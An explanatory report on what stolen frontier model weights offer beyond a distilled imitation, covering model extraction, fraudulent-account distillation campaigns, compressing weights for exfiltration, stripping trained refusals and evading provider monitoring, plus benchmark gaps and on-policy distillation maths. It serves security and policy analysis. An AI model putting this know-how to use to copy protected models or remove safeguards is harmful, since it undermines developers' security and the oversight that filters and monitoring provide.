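# What Stolen Model Weights Offer Beyond a Distilled Imitation

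## What does a weight thief hold, and what does a distiller hold?

A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, consists of a fairly short program and a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model responds to any text. RAND, an American research institute, describes them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Companies with the strongest models therefore mostly keep their weights secret and sell answers through an API, an interface that takes in a customer's text and sends back the model's reply. Other developers, many of them Chinese, release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

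A rival company, criminal group or foreign government that wants a secret model for itself can become a thief, by breaking in or bribing someone to copy the weights. It can also become a distiller, by buying access like any customer, asking the model a great many questions and training its own model on the replies. Theft is much harder, so it matters how much more the thief gets. Discussions of weight theft tend to skip that question because they compare the thief with someone who has no weights at all.

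### How a model works and where its safeguards sit

Language models handle text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which may have a hundred thousand entries or more. The software around the model picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The complete set of probabilities at one step is called the output distribution. An API customer normally sees only the token that the software picked.

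Models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and after each batch the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. The resulting model has broad knowledge and can continue a text, but it does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, first with example conversations and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm reinforces the behaviour that scored well. Current models also learn at this stage to write a long reasoning trace before the answer. Providers now mostly hide or summarise that trace.

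The weights file is the product of expensive training. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who directs RAND's Meselson Center and led its study of weight security, cited estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra. He compared these with a cost of less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens once the weights exist. Training has become more expensive since those older models were built.

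Post-training also teaches a model to refuse some requests, such as help with building a weapon. These refusals are stored in the weights, mixed in with everything else the model has learned. Providers add filters and account monitoring around the model. The filters, often smaller models, check what customers send and what the model writes back, and block what looks dangerous. For account monitoring, the provider keeps logs, looks for patterns of abuse over weeks and closes the accounts responsible. Someone who copies the weights gets the trained refusals but not the filters or the monitoring, which stay on the provider's servers.

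### How a distiller makes an imitation

A distiller begins by choosing prompts, each of which costs money and may attract attention. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) describes two ways to copy a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, with fewer queries. The attacker can query only the inputs on which the copy is still most uncertain, and can also train the copy on a large set of inputs without querying them. For a language model, the prompts might be programming problems, exam questions or long tasks for a software agent.

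Next the distiller collects the answers. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both said early in 2026 that the Chinese firms DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax were behind large campaigns of this kind. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on the practice. In a passage quoted by Defense One (2026), the agencies described requests travelling through the developers' own APIs, cloud companies that resell the models, and third-party aggregators that obscure who is asking. The agencies put the total collected at billions of tokens since 2024.

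Finally, the distiller trains the imitating model, called the student, on the teacher's answers. The student can be trained from scratch, but starting from a published open-weight model is much cheaper. Training adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's answer to each prompt more probable, token by token, as pretraining does with ordinary text. The distiller then tests the student and collects more of the teacher's answers in areas where the student is weak. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and Nevo said that many familiar open models were distilled from closed ones. The American companies object to outsiders distilling their models against their terms of use.

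The distiller also ends up with a file of weights. It keeps the file on its own machines, with no provider filtering its use or reviewing the logs, and can train the model further or take it apart. *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (Washington Examiner, 2026) quotes a memo by White House science adviser Michael Kratsios saying that distillation campaigns let foreign actors strip security protocols from the resulting models. Stripping safeguards is usually listed among the things weight thieves can do, but Kratsios attributed it to people who had stolen no weights. So a fair account of what theft offers has to subtract whatever owning the imitation already provides.

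### The original and the imitation

Jagielski and Papernot provide terms for how the two files do differ. An attacker who wants a useful product cares about accuracy, which is how often the copy gets answers right. An attacker who wants to learn about the particular target, perhaps to attack it later, cares about fidelity, which is how often the copy gives the same answers as the target, including the wrong ones. A functionally equivalent copy has perfect fidelity and matches the target on every possible input. A copy can be more accurate than the target and still have poor fidelity, because it corrects mistakes that a faithful copy would repeat.

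They also tested whether training on a model's answers could ever reach that limit. They supposed an attacker who knew everything about how the defender had trained the model, including the architecture, data and training algorithm. To simulate this, they ran the defender's own training procedure twice and compared the results. The two models differed because the random starting weights, the random order of the data and small irregularities in the graphics chips each slightly changed the course of training. If the developer cannot make the same model twice by training, a distiller with only the answers will not do it either. This hardly matters to distillers who want a capable model, but it is important to anyone who wants to know how the original itself would behave.

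Copying a model exactly through an API requires solving for the weights mathematically instead of training towards them. Jagielski and Papernot managed it for networks with two layers. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites only small successes of this sort, on a simple classifier and the final layer of a language model. Nevo was reluctant to rule out more, and he tried to weaken the standard objection that nobody can recover 10 trillion bits of weights from a billion bits of answers. Models still work reasonably well with four bits in place of every sixteen, which cuts the target to a quarter. Many large models also divide their work among "experts", say eight, and an attacker might want only one of them, which leaves roughly 310 billion bits. Nevo put ChatGPT's output in 2024 at 100 billion bits a day or more. An attacker receiving a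 tenth of that output would collect that many bits in about a month.

But the calculation removes only one obstacle, the amount of information the answers can carry. They must also carry the right information, and the experts in such models are usually parts of individual layers, so nobody could extract one and run it as a smaller model. Nevo himself knew of no attack that had taken a whole frontier model through its API.

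A thief who smuggles weights out over a network has good reason to compress them first, since a smaller file takes less time to move and is harder for defenders to notice. Brown and colleagues compressed a small open model, Qwen2-1.5B, to about one bit per parameter, where sixteen is usual. They then repaired it with a billion tokens of further training, about 0.01% of what its developer had used for pretraining. The repaired model lost 1.6% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. A network with random weights scored no better than chance after the same training, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed file. A larger model, Qwen2-7B, got far less repair training and did worse. A thief might therefore hold a slightly damaged copy, but unlike a student, that copy descends directly from the teacher's weights.

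### Three comparisons that people run together

With stolen weights, Nevo says, "you can pretty much do whatever you want". The thief runs the model independently, so API monitoring no longer matters, and can fine-tune away the trained guardrails. This is right as a comparison between a thief and an ordinary API customer, and that comparison suited Nevo's purpose of persuading companies to guard the weights. But nearly the same is true of a distiller with a finished student model, so the comparison doesn't show what theft adds for someone who could distil instead.

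The comparison between thief and distiller depends mainly on how good the imitation is. Brown and colleagues say that models distilled through queries alone typically fall well short of the teacher, but Nevo warned against assuming that they always will.

A third actor simply downloads the best open-weight model, without stealing or querying anything. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* treats this option as the main reason to doubt that stolen weights would fetch a high price: if open models are only a couple of months behind the frontier, stolen frontier weights add little value. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, from October 2026, cites researchers who think such models are closing the gap between China and the United States. The download is the baseline for judging what the thief and the distiller gain, since it costs almost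 nothing and distillers often start from it anyway.

The marginal gain from theft is what the stolen weights allow beyond the thief's best alternative, so it depends on who the thief is. A small criminal group's only realistic alternative may be to download a publicly released model. A well-funded laboratory with chips and engineers can run a distillation campaign instead, so it gains less from theft.

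A distiller cannot copy a model that has no public API, because distillation requires the model's answers to questions. Banerjee sees real value in stealing a model that its developer uses only internally, especially if it speeds up AI research. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on laboratory security, lists other internal models: versions without safeguards that staff use for testing, versions trained for extra ability in areas such as hacking, and "model organisms", which researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave to study the results. For any of these, the thief should be compared with the downloader, or with a distiller working from an older public model.

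### Five claimed advantages and two questions

People who worry about weight theft say a thief has five advantages over someone outside the company: seeing full output distributions, removing safeguards, training the model further, using it unmetered and unobserved, and studying its internals. For each advantage, we can ask whether the distiller's student model offers it too and, if so, how much better the original is.

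| Claimed advantage | Does the student offer it too? | What decides how much better the original is |
|---|---|---|
| Full output distributions | Only the student's own; the teacher's stay with the provider | How much more a new model learns from probabilities than from text |
| Removal of safeguards | Yes; no filter or monitor surrounds the student | What the original can do, once unguarded, that the student cannot |
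| Further training | Yes | Whether a stronger starting point still shows at the end |
| Unmetered, unobserved use | Yes, after a copying stage that the provider charges for and may notice | Quality for a given amount of computing, since the original may be larger |
| Study of internals | Only the student's own | Whether the student's internals resemble the teacher's |

A distiller is already free to remove safeguards, train the model further and use it privately, and lacks only the original model's quality. The thief's advantage in these three areas therefore shrinks as imitations improve. A student model also has its own output probabilities and internal workings, but no student, however good, can provide the teacher's. It is still unsettled whether anyone needs them.

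### What the evidence consists of

As of early December 2026, no developer has publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. Two older leaks come closest, but neither company had guarded the file very closely, and Nevo played down both. In 2023 someone published the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA, which Meta was already giving to almost anyone who asked and planned to release anyway. In 2024 an employee of a customer of the French company Mistral anonymously uploaded a Mistral model, known as Miqu, to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. It was stronger than the models Mistral gave away but weaker than its best. Mistral's chief executive jokingly suggested that the uploader add an attribution.

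The incidents of 2026 are more serious as security failures, but none was a theft of this kind. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts how an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model in April through a contractor's access. The group could use the model, but the essay doesn't report that they copied its weights. According to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026), researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI got as far as OpenAI's private code in a test.

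In October, criminals broke into Fireworks AI, a company that hosts and customises models for other businesses, and reached some weights belonging to a few customers. 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, calls these weights incomplete, and 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, calls them unfinished, which could mean partial files or models still in training. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, mentions only datasets and "other AI-related data". Fireworks is not a frontier developer, and 杨 reports that the attackers wanted access to models that they could resell.

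The lack of a confirmed case offers a little evidence about criminals, who tend to sell or publish what they take, and very little about governments. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that the law does not always oblige a company to report such an incident. A victim may also not know. The Washington Times (2024) carried a second-hand account of a laboratory security official who was unconcerned because no Chinese model had appeared that resembled the laboratory's own. Gladstone AI, the consultancy that passed the story on, was baffled that anyone expected thieves to put what they had stolen on public display. Banerjee gives a reason why a state would not, which is that the developer could train a secret trigger phrase into its model and use it to recognise a stolen copy. *Closing the AI Security Gap* judges current defences good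 enough to stop criminal syndicates and insiders but not states, and states have the most reason to keep a theft quiet.

Researchers have no stolen frontier model to examine, so they work with stand-ins. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model is in nearly the same technical position as a thief, because they can run the file on their own hardware without being monitored. Experiments on such models can therefore show how easily refusals can be removed, how far further training can take the model and what can be learned from its internals. Experiments that train a student model to imitate a teacher cover the distiller's side. The remaining evidence consists of developers' and governments' accounts of distillation campaigns, which come from parties with an interest in the matter, and the judgement of specialists, such as the thirty or so whom Nevo's team consulted.

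Open-weight models are imperfect stand-ins for stolen ones, and tests on them can mislead in either direction. The best open models trail the best closed ones, so these tests may understate what a thief could do with frontier weights. But a download comes with documentation and working code, while a thief may have to work out parts of the architecture alone. Developers who plan to publish weights also know that filters and monitoring won't apply to downloaded copies. They therefore have more reason to leave dangerous material out of training, or to build in refusals that are harder to remove, than developers who expect their weights to stay secret.

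## How close does a distilled imitation come to the original?

The quality gap between the original and the imitation sets an upper limit on most of the value of stolen weights. That gap has shrunk considerably since 2023.

In 2023, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Human raters found the imitations about as good as ChatGPT, but the imitations had hardly improved on tests of knowledge and coding. They had picked up ChatGPT's fluent, well-organised style without its ability, and the researchers advised anyone who wanted a better open model to start from a stronger base model.

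Reasoning data changed this. A reasoning trace contains the teacher's intermediate steps, checks and abandoned attempts as well as its answer, so the student practises a way of working that it can carry over to new problems. Recordings of an agent working through a long programming task have the same advantage. The AI researcher Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, thinks people have oversold distillation, but still considers data from frontier models an efficient way to get a new model reasoning, especially when the developer mixes it in before pretraining has finished.

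### The campaigns and who counted them

Anthropic published its first figures in February 2026, when *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The three companies mostly wanted to copy Claude's abilities in reasoning, coding and operating other software. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a checklist, which gave it a scoring system for its own reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

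By September the numbers were far larger. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic attributed new campaigns to seven Chinese developers and gave counts for five.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
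| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day, which is still not much text by the standards of model training. If an average exchange yielded a thousand tokens (a guess), Alibaba would have collected about 150 billion tokens. Going by Brown and colleagues' figures, that is 1.5% of the roughly ten trillion tokens the company used to pretrain even its small Qwen2-1.5B model. Distilled data can matter as much as people think only if a small amount of it, on the right tasks, greatly improves a model in the later stages of training.

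The exchange counts overstate the companies' training data in some ways and understate it in others. Some exchanges never became training examples. Zhipu used most of its three million to clean up reasoning text it had already collected, and Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude. But SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors who had logged other people's conversations, and a purchase like that doesn't show up in Anthropic's logs under the buyer's name.

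Nobody outside Anthropic can check the figures, because only Anthropic sees its traffic. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, repeats the company's earlier counts in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, but warns that they are the provider's allegations and cover different periods. One count is of 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June, which overlaps with the period in the table, so the two numbers shouldn't be added. A second source would be useful because Anthropic competes with these developers and in February used the campaigns as an argument for keeping advanced chips out of China. However, the company did explain that it identified the culprits by matching payment methods, internet addresses and request metadata, and that in DeepSeek's case it traced accounts to particular researchers.

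In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six developers and called distillation the core of the developers' strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies also named the models that were distilled and the models trained on their outputs. They said, for example, that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best generally available model, to train Kimi K3.

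Some details in the advisory are doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The research group Epoch AI dates those two releases to August and September 2025, after the stated period and long after R1 came out. Perhaps the agencies had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind. The claim that Kimi K3 imitates Fable 5 is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account from the same month, in which Moonshot's traffic went overwhelmingly to Claude Opus, an older line. Anthropic mentions just one distillation case involving Fable or the more powerful Mythos models, which is Zhipu's attempt on Fable. Moonshot may have bought Fable transcripts from resellers, or the agencies may know something that Anthropic doesn't. Either way, it isn't certain that K3 is an imitation of Fable 5 in particular.

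### Scores on the usual tests

In NSTM-4, a White House memorandum sent to federal agencies in April 2026, Kratsios wrote that covertly distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as quoted by Defense One. The summary in Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) adds, however, that covert distillation campaigns let foreign companies release cheaper products that perform comparably on select benchmarks.

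The Epoch Capabilities Index, the usual measure of overall ability, combines more than fifty benchmarks into one number. SCSP cites scores of 163 for Fable 5 and 158 for Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, K3 was about four months behind Fable 5.

That estimate is rough. Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for leading models this spring were around ten points wide, twice the difference between K3 and Fable 5. Points also don't convert reliably into months. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 8 points and by four months, but at the average rate of progress 8 points would take nearly seven months. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on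 average since 2023, and never by less than four.

K3 has beaten Fable 5 on some individual tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), counts 12 wins for K3 in the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish. K3 also ranked first on a leaderboard where people compare web pages built by models, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, gave K3 office-style assignments that each took nearly an hour. It rated K3's analysis level with Fable 5's but found the presentation comparatively weak, roughly the reverse of what Gudibande and colleagues saw in 2023.

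A student can outperform its teacher on a particular test because it usually has more than one teacher and because its developer keeps training it after distillation. In Jagielski and Papernot's terms, distillers like Moonshot want accuracy and don't care about fidelity.

### Unfamiliar problems and long tasks

Developers choose which benchmark results to publish, and they can train on problems very similar to the public ones. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) avoids these problems by running its own tests, some of them secret. In April CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that looked about two months behind the American frontier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose. CAISI, which had committed to its list of tests before seeing any results, put the lag at about eight months.

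These are some of the scores, as percentages. CAISI built PortBench and has not published it, and few outsiders have seen the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles it used.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| Graduate science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| Fixing bugs in public code (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74 | 79 | 81 |
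| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| Rewriting a program in another language (PortBench) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set) | 46 | 63 | 79 |

V4 Pro looks nearly equal to the American models in the first three rows but not in the last three. Test secrecy explains only part of the difference, since the hacking challenges are public. Difficulty also matters. Any strong model now gets nearly every question right on the mathematics test, so its scores no longer separate them.

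CAISI turns results like these into a single scale by treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θ and each task *j* a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI then stretches the scale so that 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

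CAISI found much the same with Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June. Zhipu rated the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on the unpublished PortBench and matched GPT-5.2, a model six months older, in overall ability.

The largest gaps appear in long attacks on computer networks. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tested K3 on a simulated company network where an attacker has to complete 32 steps in sequence, about twenty hours' work for a human expert. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two best publicly released closed models completed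 it in six and seven out of ten.

A long chain like this magnifies small differences. If every step were equally hard and one mistake ended the attempt, a model that finished one time in ten would succeed at about 93% of steps, and a model that finished six or seven times in ten would succeed at 98 or 99%. Those two models would look close on a test of single steps. Real steps vary in difficulty, and a model can often recover from a mistake, but this is one reason short benchmarks can make an imitation look closer to the original than it is.

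Network attacks may also be unusually hard to distill. Providers block many hacking requests, so a student model sees fewer good examples of that work than of ordinary programming. AISI separately tested two open models from Chinese developers, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2 lagged by about four months on short, narrow tasks and by nearly seven on the simulated network. AISI cautions that it has only a few such simulations and cannot tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.

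The gap is smaller on some long tasks, including K3's hour-long office assignments. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3 came second to Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a set of difficult software engineering projects. The evidence best fits a pattern in which imitations do well on the kinds of long work their developers trained them for and do worse on unfamiliar work. But K3 scored only about 39% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, far behind the best American models according to The Decoder, even though every developer trains for mathematics.

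Four to eight months is thus a fair estimate of the general gap between the best closed models and their strongest Chinese competitors in 2026, and the gap is larger on the hardest tasks. It also changes over time. Anthropic had already released Fable 5.1 by September, so comparing K3 with Fable 5 shows the gap for only one month in the summer.

### Did distillation close the gap?

Moonshot reportedly trained K3 on Claude's answers, and K3 scores nearly as well as Claude. SCSP warns against concluding that the training caused the high scores, because index scores cannot separate what Chinese engineers achieved themselves from what they gained by distilling.

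The timing gives little support to the idea that more distillation narrows the gap. By SCSP's approximate reading of the Epoch index, China was 26 points behind in September 2023, 3 points behind when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and 9 points behind by November 2025. So the gap was narrowest more than a year before the very large campaigns of 2026. The agencies say DeepSeek was already distilling when it made R1, but nobody has published a volume for that period that can be compared with the later ones.

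The agencies infer the importance of distillation from its scale and sophistication. Companies don't run thousands of fake accounts to collect data they consider useless, so the scale is evidence that they value the data. It is weaker evidence of how much the data improved their models. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, an American legal analysis published by Just Security in spring 2026, called for sanctions on the developers but noted that the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any one of them.

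Chinese developers also used Claude for work other than imitating it. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used it to help build training infrastructure and research new model designs, and Zhipu used it to write tasks and filter training data. A capable assistant speeds up that work even if no one trains a student on its replies. It is also getting harder to tell which model a student learned from. In *How distillation is used today*, the AI researcher Lambert expects developers to distil more from strong open-weight models, which anyone may query without limit. If a student learned from an open model that had itself learned from Claude, it is hard to say which of the two its ability came from.

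Anthropic holds that the rapid advances of these laboratories depend in significant part on American models, but Beren expects that cutting off access would not hamper them much. The direct test would be to train the same student model twice, with and without the teacher's data, and compare the results on problems outside that data. Anthropic says its own research found a significant gain in coding, reasoning and agentic work from fewer exchanges than the distillers had collected, but it gave no figures. An outside laboratory could run the same experiment with an open model as the teacher.

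The answer affects who benefits from theft. If K3's quality came mostly from distillation, any group with money and chips could hope to train a student about as good. If it came mostly from the skill of Moonshot's own engineers, a less skilled group that collected the same answers would end up with a much worse model, and the original weights would be worth more to that group. But that group could also download the best open-weight model, in which case theft would gain it only the four to eight months.

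### Models that outsiders cannot query

All these estimates concern models that anyone with an account can use. Every campaign that Anthropic described in September targeted such a model. The company had observed no attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public. It may have missed some, but the most likely explanation is that distillers need a great many answers and had no way to get them. Thousands of fake accounts don't help when a company approves each customer individually, and a campaign of millions of exchanges would stand out among so few users. Even the group that got into Mythos Preview through a contractor could only have collected answers until someone noticed.

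How much a distiller misses depends on the skill. In CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, against 41% for GPT-5.5, 38% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 21% for GLM-5.2. A thief with the Mythos Preview weights in early July would therefore have had a much better tool for this work than those public models, let alone a student trained on their answers. But Mythos Preview was only two points ahead of GPT-5.5 on PortBench, and GPT-5.5 beat it on the hacking challenges. Anyone who wanted a model that programs well could have queried GPT-5.5 instead.

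If the developer sells a smaller model distilled from a secret one, an outsider may get some of the secret model's ability by distilling the smaller model. Otherwise, the outsider has to wait until the developer releases the secret model, then collect its answers and train on them. MiniMax showed that the collecting can start within a day of release. A thief avoids the whole delay, including the months when only the developer has the model. If the developer never releases the model, only theft can copy it directly.

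## What do full output distributions and hidden reasoning add?

A thief who runs the weights can see the teacher's output distributions and its full reasoning traces. Both help train another model, but a distiller has to do without them or get them by trickery.

### Training on text and training on probabilities

Suppose the teacher and the student have read the same text and are about to produce the next token. The teacher gives each token *k* the probability p(k), and the student gives it q(k). A distiller with only text sees one token, x, which the teacher's software drew at random according to p. Training then minimises

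text loss = −log q(x),

which is small when the student also gave x a high probability. Someone who has the whole distribution can instead minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are:

distribution loss = Σ p(k) log [p(k) / q(k)],

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary.

On average, the two losses train the student in the same way. Token *k* comes up with probability p(k), so the text loss averages −Σ p(k) log q(k). That equals the distribution loss plus −Σ p(k) log p(k), which depends only on the teacher. The gradients, which determine how training adjusts the student's weights, are therefore identical on average. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) also states that sampled text "arrives at the same objective".

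Training on sampled text is noisier than training on the teacher's full distribution. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, to which the teacher gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The table shows how strongly one training example pushes the student's raw score for each token. With the full distribution, the push on token k is p(k) − q(k), where p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's. With text, the push is 1 − q(k) for the sampled token and −q(k) for the others.

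| What the student trains on | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's full distribution | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Text, when A comes up (70% of the time) | +0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Text, when B comes up (20%) | −0.5 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| Text, when C comes up (10%) | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| Text, on average | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Three times out of ten, training on the text lowers the student's probability of A, even though the teacher assigns A a higher probability than the student does. The updates move the student in the right direction only on average, over many examples.

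Rare tokens take the most samples to estimate. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.01, the standard error of an estimate from n samples is √(0.01 × 0.99 / n). Reducing that error to 0.005, half the token's probability, takes about 400 samples for one token at one position in one text. For the same relative precision, a token with probability p needs roughly 4/p samples, or 40,000 if its probability is one in ten thousand. Someone with the weights can compute the exact probability of every token in the vocabulary in a single pass.

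A distiller would also have trouble collecting those samples, because each must come from the same position in the same text. Some APIs let customers write the beginning of the model's answer, which would fix the position. But Anthropic removed that feature starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, according to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026). Without it, a distiller can only ask the whole question again, and the answers soon diverge. APIs also used to return token probabilities fairly freely, but Libon and colleagues note that many providers have restricted them because they make models easier to copy.

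In practice, a distiller doesn't need to estimate the distribution at any one position, because the student sees millions of similar positions and the errors average out across them. This is why students trained on text alone can be so good. The probabilities help most when answers are scarce, for instance because the provider keeps closing the distiller's accounts or rarely lets the model demonstrate the skill.

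### When the student writes and the teacher scores

A student that learns from the teacher's answers practises only in situations the teacher gets into. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher would never make, it has no practice at recovering, and on a long task the errors compound. On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the answer. The teacher then reads it and supplies, for every token, the probability that it would have given to that token at that point. The student's penalty for each token x that it wrote is

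log q(x) − log p(x),

which is large when the student was confident and the teacher thinks the token unlikely. Averaged over the student's own writing, this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the two models swapped round.

Thinking Machines Lab demonstrates on-policy distillation with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because the ice melts. The small student model treated it as arithmetic and got it wrong. The larger teacher model gave low probabilities to the words that began the student's mistaken reasoning, but not to the final answer, which followed from everything before it. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have shown only that the final answer was wrong. It provides a roughly fixed number of bits per attempt, while the amount on-policy distillation provides grows with the length of the answer.

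An API that returns only text cannot support this, because training the student requires the teacher's probabilities for tokens that the teacher didn't output. Estimating them by repeated sampling is impractical, since the tokens that matter are improbable and each would take hundreds of queries or more.

A distiller without the teacher's full output probabilities can ask the teacher to grade the student's answers in words, as DeepSeek did with Claude, but this yields a mark for each answer, or at best some comments, rather than a score for every token. The distiller can also train a second model to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and reward the student when the second model mistakes its answers for the teacher's. But the second model has to learn the teacher's habits from the same limited supply of text.

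### What the experiments found

Alibaba's Qwen team compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning on a small, 8-billion-parameter model. These figures come from the team's Qwen3 technical report, as reproduced by Thinking Machines Lab, and are percentages except in the last column.

| Training | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA-Diamond (science) | Chip time (GPU hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
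| Teacher's text only | 55.0 | 55.6 | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave a better model with a tenth of the computing. Thinking Machines Lab also compared it with collecting more text, which is usually a distiller's realistic alternative. It trained a Qwen3 model of the same size on 400,000 prompts with a teacher's written answers, and the model scored 60% on the mathematics test. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. From the learning curve, the company estimated that training on text alone would have needed about two million prompts to reach 70%. It estimated that on-policy distillation used a ninth of the computing if the text already existed and about a thirtieth if the teacher had to write it first.

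The two million figure is an extrapolation, and the mathematics test has only thirty questions, so a ten-point difference is three questions. Training on a teacher's text alone can also take a model of this size well past 70%. Thinking Machines Lab cites a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek trained on its own R1 model's answers, which scored 86%, higher than any of the on-policy results above. DeepSeek did not specify how many prompts it used. So in these tests the teacher's probabilities let the student reach a given score with much less training, but not a higher score than text alone can produce.

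The savings can be larger when the student closely resembles the teacher. Thinking Machines Lab improved a base model with reinforcement learning, then used the improved version to teach the original. The student caught up in fewer than 10 training steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning, and the company estimates that this took 50 to 100 times less computing. The student came close to the teacher even when it practised on a single mathematics problem, attempted 5,120 times. A method that needs so few prompts would help a distiller, who otherwise has to think up and pay for a great many.

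A thief would not get this automatically. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that the method works only if the student and teacher have compatible patterns of thinking and the teacher can do something new to the student. Thinking Machines Lab first trains its students on a teacher's text, because the scoring can only strengthen behaviour that the student already shows occasionally. In its simplest form, the method also requires both models to divide text into the same tokens. A thief who wanted to use Claude's weights to improve a Qwen model would therefore probably start by having Claude write a large amount of ordinary training text. The thief could instead make the student from the stolen model itself, for example by removing some of its layers.

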